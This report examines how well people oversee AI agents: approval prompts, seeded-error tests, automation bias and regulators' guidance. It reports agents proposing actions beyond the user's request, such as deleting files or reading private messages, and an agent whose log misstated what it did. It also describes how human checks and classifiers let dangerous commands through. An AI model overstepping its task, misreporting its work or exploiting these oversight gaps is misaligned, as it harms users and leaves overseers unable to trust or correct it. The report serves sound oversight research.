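In March 2026, Intercom began charging for handoffs to a person that a customer has built into the instructions for a task given to Fin, its support agent. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that customers were using Fin for billing problems and disputed transactions, where their own policies often required a person to confirm the result. Fin could gather the details and do much of the work, but Intercom earned nothing if a person finished the job. The handoffs it now charges for don't count towards Fin's resolution rate. The change removes a reason for Intercom to discourage sensible handoffs, but it also lets the company charge for more conversations.

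The IRS changed how people move from its chatbot to staff. Originally, taxpayers could verify their identity only if they chose the right options in the chatbot. Those who chose other options could still reach staff, but the staff couldn't discuss their accounts and might have to send them to the phone line. Managers thought this was one reason chats went unresolved, and in March 2025 the IRS began testing identity checks partway through a chat. Staff could then spend 15 to 20 minutes waiting for someone to create an online account, so in November 2025 the IRS added a notice to the chatbot telling people they needed one. TIGTA's chat totals end in 2024, too early to show whether either change helped.

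Salesforce has a new job called evaluation manager, according to Stauber, who works on AI at the company. The evaluation manager tests the quality of the help agent's answers and analyses the results. These tests can reveal a wrong answer even if the customer accepted it.

### What a sudden change can reveal

The best argument for handoff rates is that they are available quickly. Tableau's *Agentforce on Salesforce Help* describes a scorecard for Salesforce's help agent that includes the handoff rate and refreshes every two hours. By contrast, counting the customers who return within a week takes at least a week.

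A sharp rise is also easy to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose an agent has 500 conversations every two hours and usually hands off 100 of them (20%). Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 18. If the agent then loses its connection to the order records and hands off every question about an order, and those make up 30% of conversations, handoffs rise to 220 (all 150 order questions and 20% of the other 350).

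Breaking the handoff rate down by topic would point to the fault. Salesforce's *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores* gives a fictional example that uses abandonment rates instead. In it, 27% of users abandon a resort's booking agent, with rates of 38% for water activities and 8% for general questions. The manager traces the problem to an ambiguous instruction in the part of the agent that books water activities.

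Handoff rates can also reveal outages at a model supplier. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026, and Claude was down for nearly three hours, according to *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), a press release from the telecoms company Backspace. A support agent that depended on one of these models and sent customers to staff when it failed would have had a spike in handoffs. If the outage also disabled the handoff itself, the rate could have fallen to zero, so an alarm should respond to sudden drops as well as rises.

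## How many errors do human reviewers let through, and why?

Developers who approve an agent's commands and doctors who sign AI-drafted messages are better placed than customers to notice a mistake, and checking is part of their job. Researchers test how many mistakes these reviewers catch by planting known ones, called seeded errors, among an agent's outputs. The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch is their detection rate.

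In recent experiments, reviewers let through 24% to 86% of planted errors, depending on the task and how the software presented it.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex. It also says that most of the commands are probably safe, in which case even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

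Anthropic tested this more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

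The post announces a feature called auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action instead of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
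| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All commands | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (about 5%), an even lower share than they caught of the rest. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position, which would have partly solved this problem.

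The sample is large enough that chance alone would shift the overall figure only within a range of about 12% to 16%. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers worked in an environment built for the study. A destructive command could not have harmed anything they cared about, and some may have assumed that the vendor had made the environment safe. Developers might be more careful with their own projects. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder, and real mistakes are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command.

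Anthropic was also assessing its own product, a week before making it the default on most plans. It has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and it reports that auto mode's users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, so the result is hard to judge, because a check that blocked everything would have stopped every dangerous command. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the feature is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

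Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have given the agent different work.

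The low detection rate makes the 3% of prompts that users reject hard to interpret. If every rejection had stopped a dangerous command, and users caught 13.6% of such commands, then about 22% of all commands would have been dangerous. That is implausibly high, so most rejections are probably of safe commands that the user didn't want.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work in words that users can compare with their original request, and changing it is easy because the agent hasn't started. People also reject sound plans to add a detail or try another approach, so the 39% isn't a detection rate. But it suggests that users' habit of approving permission prompts doesn't extend to everything the agent asks.

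### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

People did much better in an experiment with an AI personal assistant. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

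One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 requests for extra actions (40.3%) and denied about 6% of the actions that the tasks required.

| Action beyond the request | People who approved it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
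| Read private messages | 12 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Without the call to the airport, approval falls to 32%. Approving the call may not have been a mistake, because many travellers would be glad of it. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, whether or not the participant wanted it. Anthropic's testers had no comparable reason to say yes.

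The gap between 14% and 60% may be partly due to how common the bad actions were. In Yan's experiment, bad actions made up 39% of requests and participants denied about 27% of all requests, so denials were routine. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts.

The two groups also did different work. Yan's participants only had to decide, and the whole study took them about 11 minutes, so they had little time to tire. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding job when a prompt interrupted them, and they had to work out what a command would do. Most coding agents put their users in a position closer to the testers', although the users have more to lose, because nothing real was at stake in either study.

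### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 practising primary-care doctors review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated exercise, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

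Epocrates reports that for each error, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with it adequately, a detection rate of 25% to 35%. One doctor caught all four errors, and the others each sent at least one faulty message.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without editing it. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A company that counts every edit as a correction would record these edited drafts as corrected, although the error would still have reached the patient.

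The doctors didn't realize how much they had missed. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. With only 20 doctors and four errors, the exact rates could easily differ in another group.

Clinicians may also be more selective in practice than in the simulation. The 2025 abstract of *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses* reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system used AI drafts only 19.4% of the time. Doctors in the simulation had to deal with every draft, but in a clinic they can ignore one and write their own reply. Fewer faulty drafts will therefore reach patients, but this doesn't show that clinicians catch more of the errors in the drafts they use.

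### Habituation

People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. When the signal is a request for approval, the decline in scrutiny is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Perplexity, an AI search company, and Anthropic have named it a core vulnerability of human oversight. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, though the early and late testers may not have been alike.

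Some developers say they don't review AI agents' permission requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The share who read carefully is probably lower than reported, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

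Most respondents (76.6%) also said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If so, habituation might do little damage, because people would skim only the harmless requests. But 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The testers were different people in an artificial setting, but their actions are better evidence than what the survey's respondents believe about their own behavior.

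Some users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Those sessions produce no prompts, so the 97% approval rate excludes them. The rate may therefore largely omit the users who found the prompts most tiresome.

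*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 of them. The reports show that some users who turned off approval prompts lost files, but they can't show how risky turning them off is, because people rarely post about uneventful sessions.

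### Rare errors

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it rarely appears. Suppose an agent proposes one harmful command in every 500, and a developer answers 50 prompts a day. The developer will see a harmful command about once every ten working days, after hundreds of prompts that were right to approve.

Expecting to find no errors differs from habituation, because even a fresh reviewer can have that expectation. Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

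A rough comparison of the experiments includes *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which people judged a set of actions, half of them harmful. It also includes the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, but counts only the hidden faults that passed the available checks.

| Experiment | Share of items with a planted error | Share of those errors that people caught |
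|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands | One per session of up to 50 or more prompts | 14% |
| Biro and colleagues, patient messages | 22% (4 of 18) | 25% to 35% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, code | 33% (2 of 6), plus 2 with visible failures | 39% |
| Yan, assistant's actions | 39% (7 of 18) | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 50% (6 of 12) | 45% |

Detection mostly rises with the share of errors, but the studies differ in almost every other way, so the pattern could have another cause.

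Yan's other two groups are a reason for caution, because they saw a higher share of requests for extra actions and were no stricter. In one, an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions by itself and sent the rest to the participant, so 7 of the 10 requests people saw were for extra actions. They approved 46% of those, slightly more than the people who saw all 18 requests. In the other, participants set their own rules in advance, and about half of the requests that still reached them were for extra actions. They approved 67% of those, but this comparison is less reliable because they saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to decide case by case. All these groups saw a far higher share of extra actions than a working agent should produce, so the results can't show what happens when errors fall from one in ten to one in a thousand.

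Reviewers seem to check more carefully for a short time after seeing an error. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults (50%) when the task just before had failed visibly. When a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault, they caught 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from only six people, and over the whole study a visible failure made no lasting difference.

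None of these experiments varied how common errors were while holding everything else constant. It is therefore plausible but unproven that people who review agents miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If they do, a team that measures detection in a test full of errors will overestimate the share its reviewers catch in normal work.

### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong answer because a computer suggested it, even after examining the work closely. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next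 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers had the image in front of them and enough training to judge it, so inattention to a routine prompt can't fully explain their errors. Wrong advice can make people less accurate than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals whose diagnostic accuracy fell significantly below baseline when the AI's recommendation was incorrect.

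Reviewers can also let errors through because they trust an agent's account of how it reached its answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged answers from a web-browsing agent. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. But an agent can have a sensible plan and still get the answer wrong by carrying out one step badly.

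Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the software summarised the agent's work as a flowchart of its steps, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between the two designs, so difficulty may explain some of the gap. In a follow-up with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface based on the second design. People found errors faster, but their overall accuracy was about the same, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error.

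Confidence was no guide to accuracy in the programming study either. Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden faults for which Dissanayake and colleagues had results, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those cases. Skill in the programming language was a better guide. Beginners caught 17% of the faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company that chooses reviewers because they know the agent well may be selecting for the wrong kind of experience.

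### Prompts that don't show what an action will do

Sometimes a reviewer reads the whole approval prompt and still misses the problem because the prompt doesn't show it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but approving it sends the raw rows the user wanted to withhold.

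They tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Everyone judged 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
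| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last gain, between the log and the statement of the effect, could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with that prompt and 7 of 30 with the log.

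This problem is harder with coding agents because a short command can start a long program. Zhong, Liao and colleagues found 31 reports in which the approval prompt gave the user too little information. In one case, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation step. Approving it runs whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show.

This may also help explain why Yan's participants stopped more than Anthropic's testers. "Read private messages" states the effect, but the reader has to work out the effect of a shell command. A reviewer who approves a misleading prompt isn't necessarily careless, and telling them to concentrate harder won't help.

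### Time pressure

Better prompts take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 100 decisions would take 27 minutes with a short description and 64 minutes with the full log. People use agents largely to save time, and careful review can use up the time saved. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeats the purpose "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

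Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed another person, who admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing, even if quality suffered. In their programming experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The difference overstates the value of careful checking, because fixing a fault also takes time.

More time isn't always necessary. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each decision and still stopped 60% of the extra actions, probably because the descriptions were easy to understand. None of these studies gave some reviewers a deadline and others plenty of time, so the evidence for time pressure is mainly self-reported. Time pressure also fits the drop in human review at the software company that told its engineers to double their output.

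### Errors that need outside knowledge

Reviewers can't see some errors if they look only at the agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people ask a web-browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer.

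The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Nothing in the final calculation would look wrong to someone who didn't know that residents pay a different price. A participant in a later study said, "We can only validate by the path they go through".

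The agent's own account can also be wrong. One participant asked for extra items with a pizza, and the agent logged that it had added three items to the basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held only two. The participant had to look at the basket to catch the mistake.

Reviewers need outside knowledge to catch errors where professional knowledge has changed. A doctor can spot outdated vaccination advice only by knowing the current guidance or looking it up, and nothing in a fluent draft shows that the advice needs checking.

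Omissions are particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, makes this point but also cites a study in which human review worked well, cutting clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to keep looking, and a misheard word often reads oddly in its sentence. The draft about the child with diabetic ketoacidosis gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses and left out the emergency. No sentence in it read oddly, and only 5 of the 20 doctors noticed the omission.

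## How can careful approval be told from rubber-stamping?

Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it. A worker who approves 99 of 100 drafts may have read all of them or none, and the override rate is 1% either way. Anthropic's study of how people supervise Claude Code shows that even detailed usage data can fail to show whether people examined what they approved.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%, so the drop in manual approval doesn't necessarily mean that people gave up on supervision. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it, and the median is about 45 seconds.

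Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, and these were the most common:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
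| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing the code | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only the top row clearly involves correction, and it combines the agent's mistakes with information the user forgot to provide. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they interrupt for the top-row reason in about 3% of turns.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. A new user who rejects a bad command at the prompt has no reason to interrupt, so the interruption rate leaves out some of what new users correct.

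The most experienced users in the data were also unusually heavy users, who may have supervised differently from the start. The study tracked people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

An average can also hide sessions that get little supervision. Suppose experienced users interrupt 13% of turns when they approve each action and 3% when they auto-approve actions. If auto-approved sessions contain 40% of the turns, the overall rate is 9%, which doesn't show that people are watching least closely where the agent has the most freedom.

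Interruptions also don't show the mistakes that users missed. To learn about those, a team has to measure how people review, or test whether they catch errors the team already knows about.

### Time spent before approving

Timing can prove that a proper review didn't happen. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, which is faster than anyone can read and analyse them.

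A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful approval than a short one is of rubber-stamping. If a developer leaves a permission prompt open for ten minutes while making coffee, the recorded review time will include those ten minutes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests using review times to detect rubber-stamping. One warning sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Another is that people spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work. These proposals are drawn from research on other kinds of automation, and both patterns can also appear when people review carefully. People get faster with practice, and a good summary can make a complicated action quick to check.

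Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, compared review times with a direct test of attention. They built Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time, and gave it to students in a first-year programming course. As an attention check, Clover occasionally suggested a line that worked against the student's goal, such as lowering a counter that needed to go up. Students, who didn't know about the checks, passed if they ignored the line or changed it immediately after accepting it, and otherwise failed.

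The 55 students in the analysis took an average of 12.2 seconds to respond to a suggestion, and those who took longer tended to fail fewer checks. The correlation was weak (−0.26), and with so few students, it could be due to chance.

Hutchison and colleagues also point out that a quick response can signal expertise, because an experienced programmer may recognise a bad suggestion at once while a beginner is still working out what it means. Participants in Yan's experiment were also quick, and they still stopped most of the extra actions. A team could reasonably use very short approval times to choose which approvals to recheck, but if it required a minimum reading time, people would mainly learn to wait before clicking.

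### Attention checks

Results on Clover's checks were much more strongly linked to how often students accepted suggestions. Students who more often pressed Tab to accept a line without immediately changing it tended to fail more of the checks (a correlation of 0.73). This seems to support treating a high acceptance rate as a sign of carelessness.

But part of that link is built into the measure, because failing a check means accepting a suggestion. If students accepted suggestions at random without reading them, each at a different rate, those who accepted 80% would fail about 80% of the checks, and those who accepted 20% would fail about 20%. Acceptance and failure rates would correlate almost perfectly, even though no student was more careful than another.

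It is more informative to compare how often the same person accepts ordinary suggestions and planted ones:

| Reviewer | Ordinary suggestions accepted | Planted errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts most things unread | 80% | 80% |
| Rejects most things unread | 20% | 20% |
| Reads before deciding | 80% | 10% |

The careful reviewer in the bottom row accepts as many ordinary suggestions as the careless one in the top row. They differ in the gap between the two columns, which is roughly the detection rate minus the false-correction rate, since some ordinary suggestions will be wrong too. A team that tracks only failed checks would highly rate a reviewer who rejects nearly everything, and would lose a lot of useful work.

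Failed checks were also only weakly correlated with the number of tests a student's finished program passed (−0.17), and a correlation that small can't be distinguished from zero in a group this size. Students could accept a bad line and repair it later. The study covered a single exercise in one course, and the students' credit didn't depend on how well they did. It is therefore better evidence about how to measure attention than about how attentive professional programmers are.

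### Falling disagreement

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether people disagree with an agent less as they tire or as its work gets more complicated. If the agent's work stays the same, a reviewer who rejects fewer drafts at the end of a shift has probably become less careful. Anthropic's testers likewise refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

Rejection rates are hard to compare over a day or session because the work may change too. A support team may handle urgent complaints first and leave simple questions for the afternoon, so rejections should fall even if reviewers stay just as careful. A coding agent may make its riskiest choices early in a task and spend the rest of the session tidying up. If the work can wait, the software can assign drafts in random order during the day so that mornings and afternoons have a similar mix.

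Detecting a change in a worker's rejection rate also takes many drafts. If a worker rejects 8 of 100 drafts in the morning and 3 of 100 in the afternoon, chance could easily explain the difference. With the same rates over 500 drafts in each half of the day (40 rejections and 15), chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Harder tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong, so people who are paying attention should intervene more often on them. Claude Code's users do interrupt more as tasks get more complex, which is some evidence that they are watching. But for agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, Anthropic found that some form of human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic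 suggests that involvement falls because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and because complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers look for more information when the stakes rise. A support worker who opens the customer's order before approving a $400 refund is probably checking the refund. One who approves it from the draft alone may still be right, but can't have compared it with the order. Workers who knew about this measure could easily defeat it by opening records without reading them.

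### Noticing an error and approving it anyway

A low override rate can also mean that reviewers see mistakes but don't feel free to correct them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of Polish job centres, which began using an algorithm to profile unemployed people. According to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change, and staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. One recalled a trainer telling them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

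Those employees may have read every case carefully. Measuring their reading time would not have revealed the problem, and a planted error would have shown that they approved it but not why. A team can investigate by privately asking reviewers whether they have approved anything they thought was wrong, and by checking whether rejecting a case causes them extra work or trouble.

Monitoring reviewers can make rubber-stamping worse. The Dutch authority warns that it can make people less willing to question an algorithm. Mitchell and colleagues add that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse in performance reviews. Workers would then have a reason to produce good numbers whether or not they review well.

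### Seeded errors

Seeding work with known errors is the most direct way to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Airport security is the best-known precedent. Software adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Researchers have used the results to assess individual screeners since at least 2005.

Data protection authorities now suggest something similar for other automated systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regularly inserting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. The Dutch authority compares the practice to mystery shopping, in which a company sends a pretend customer to test its staff.

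A seeded error must not cause harm if the reviewer misses it. A support team, for example, would need software that holds back a seeded draft after the reviewer presses send. The EDPS says to run these tests only when they won't affect the people whose cases are under review or make the reviewers' work worse.

It takes about 100 seeds to measure a detection rate to within 10 percentage points. A worker who reviews 100 drafts a day, one of them seeded, sees five seeds a week, so measuring one person would take 20 weeks. A team of 20 could collect 100 in a week, but the result would be an average that might hide one very careless reviewer.

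Errors planted to test reviewers can be easier to spot than real mistakes. To avoid this, a team can reuse errors that reviewers once approved and a customer later reported, changing the names and dates. The reused errors still cover only the kinds that someone found.

Frequent seeds can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Reviewers who know that one draft in ten is a trap may look harder than they normally would, or learn to recognise traps by their style. Using fewer seeds limits this problem but slows the measurement.

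The seeded drafts also have to stay out of the ordinary statistics. Suppose reviewers correct 20 of 1,000 real drafts and catch 6 of 10 seeded ones. The agent's correction rate is 2%, but a dashboard that includes the seeded drafts will show 2.6%.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer who misses a seeded error a break, a different task or retraining. That seems better than punishment, which would encourage reviewers to reject anything that looks slightly odd. They would catch more seeded errors, but they would also reject more good drafts.

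### A second reader

A team can also ask a second reviewer to check the same work. The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. The EDPS suggests sampling a fixed share of decisions, for example 10%, and including different kinds of outcome. For an agent, that means rechecking approvals as well as corrections, since the errors the first reviewer missed are among the approvals.

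Comparing the errors two independent readers find also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

With errors, the first reader's finds are the marked fish. Let *n₁* be the number of errors the first reader finds, *n₂* the number the second finds, and *m* the number they both find. The first reader caught *m/n₂* of the errors that the second found. If the first reader caught the same share of all *N* errors, then *n₁/N = m/n₂*, which gives:

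*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. We can test it on Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, because every planted command was dangerous and so we know the true total. We treat the testers as one reader and auto mode as the other. The testers caught 143 commands, auto mode caught 937, and 137 were caught by both. The estimate is 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978.

| | Estimate | True number |
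|---|---|---|
| All dangerous commands | 978 | 1,053 |
| Caught by the testers, auto mode or both | 943 | 943 |
| Missed by both | 35 | 110 |

A team would use this method to estimate how many errors got past both checks, and that estimate is less than a third of the true number, even though the estimated total is only 7% too low.

The formula assumes that errors caught by one reader are no easier than average for the other to catch. In Anthropic's data, auto mode blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused and 88% of those they approved. Some commands were probably more blatant, and so easier for both to catch. If the two checks had been independent, they would have caught about 127 of the same commands. They actually had 10 more in common, which lowers the estimate by 75.

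Shared blind spots can make the estimate much less accurate. If 50 of 100 errors are obvious to both readers and the other 50 are invisible to both, the readers agree perfectly because each finds the same 50. The formula then gives a total of 50 × 50 / 50 = 50, which leaves out the half that both readers missed.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reader mostly checks facts and the other mostly checks tone, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they catch nearly everything. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two readers are unlikely to object to the same acceptable draft, so someone has to confirm the reported errors before the team uses the formula.

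Small samples add further uncertainty. If the readers find 6 and 8 errors, with 3 in common, the estimated total is 16. One fewer shared error would raise it to 24, and one more would lower it to 12.

When both readers have similar training and see the same information, they are likely to share blind spots, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A second reader who can open the customer's account or run the code will catch some errors that aren't visible in the draft. This improves the review, but the formula still can't count errors that neither reader could have found.

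Another approach is to hide the agent's answer from the reviewer. The Dutch authority suggests regularly having people make a decision entirely without the algorithm. Suppose support workers who see only the customer's request choose a different refund from the agent in 12 of 100 cases, but change only 2 of 100 when they see the agent's proposal first. In some of the other 10 cases the agent may have persuaded them with good reasons, and in others they may have deferred to it. An expert who reviews those cases can determine which happened more often.

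Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. This produces the same comparison for every case and makes reviewers less likely to anchor on the agent's answer. But it means doing much of the work twice, so it makes most sense for a sample or for decisions with serious consequences.

### What regulators look for

European and British data protection authorities treat near-total agreement with a system as a possible sign that human review is only a formality. They judge a review by whether the reviewer had a real influence on the decision, and their guidance sets no minimum override rate.

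The distinction matters because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve", because EU guidelines quoted by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) still treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's output "without any actual influence on the result".

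The Spanish authority gives people who question automated decisions only "on very rare occasions" as an example of bias towards authority. The Dutch authority's draft says that tracking how often people reject an algorithm's output is a simple method that can serve as "a starting point for further investigation". The EDPS lists override frequency and error detection rate as possible measures of oversight.

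The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looked at how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers believed their managers made the decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that the tools often did. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who reviews the candidates a tool has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

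An overall override rate could easily hide rubber-stamping of one kind of recommendation. If a tool marks 50 of 100 candidates red, and the manager disagrees with it about 10 of the others, the override rate is 10%, which looks healthy, but the rate for red candidates is zero. A company should calculate the rate separately for each kind of recommendation. The same applies to an agent whose reviewers examine large refunds closely but approve refusals with little scrutiny.

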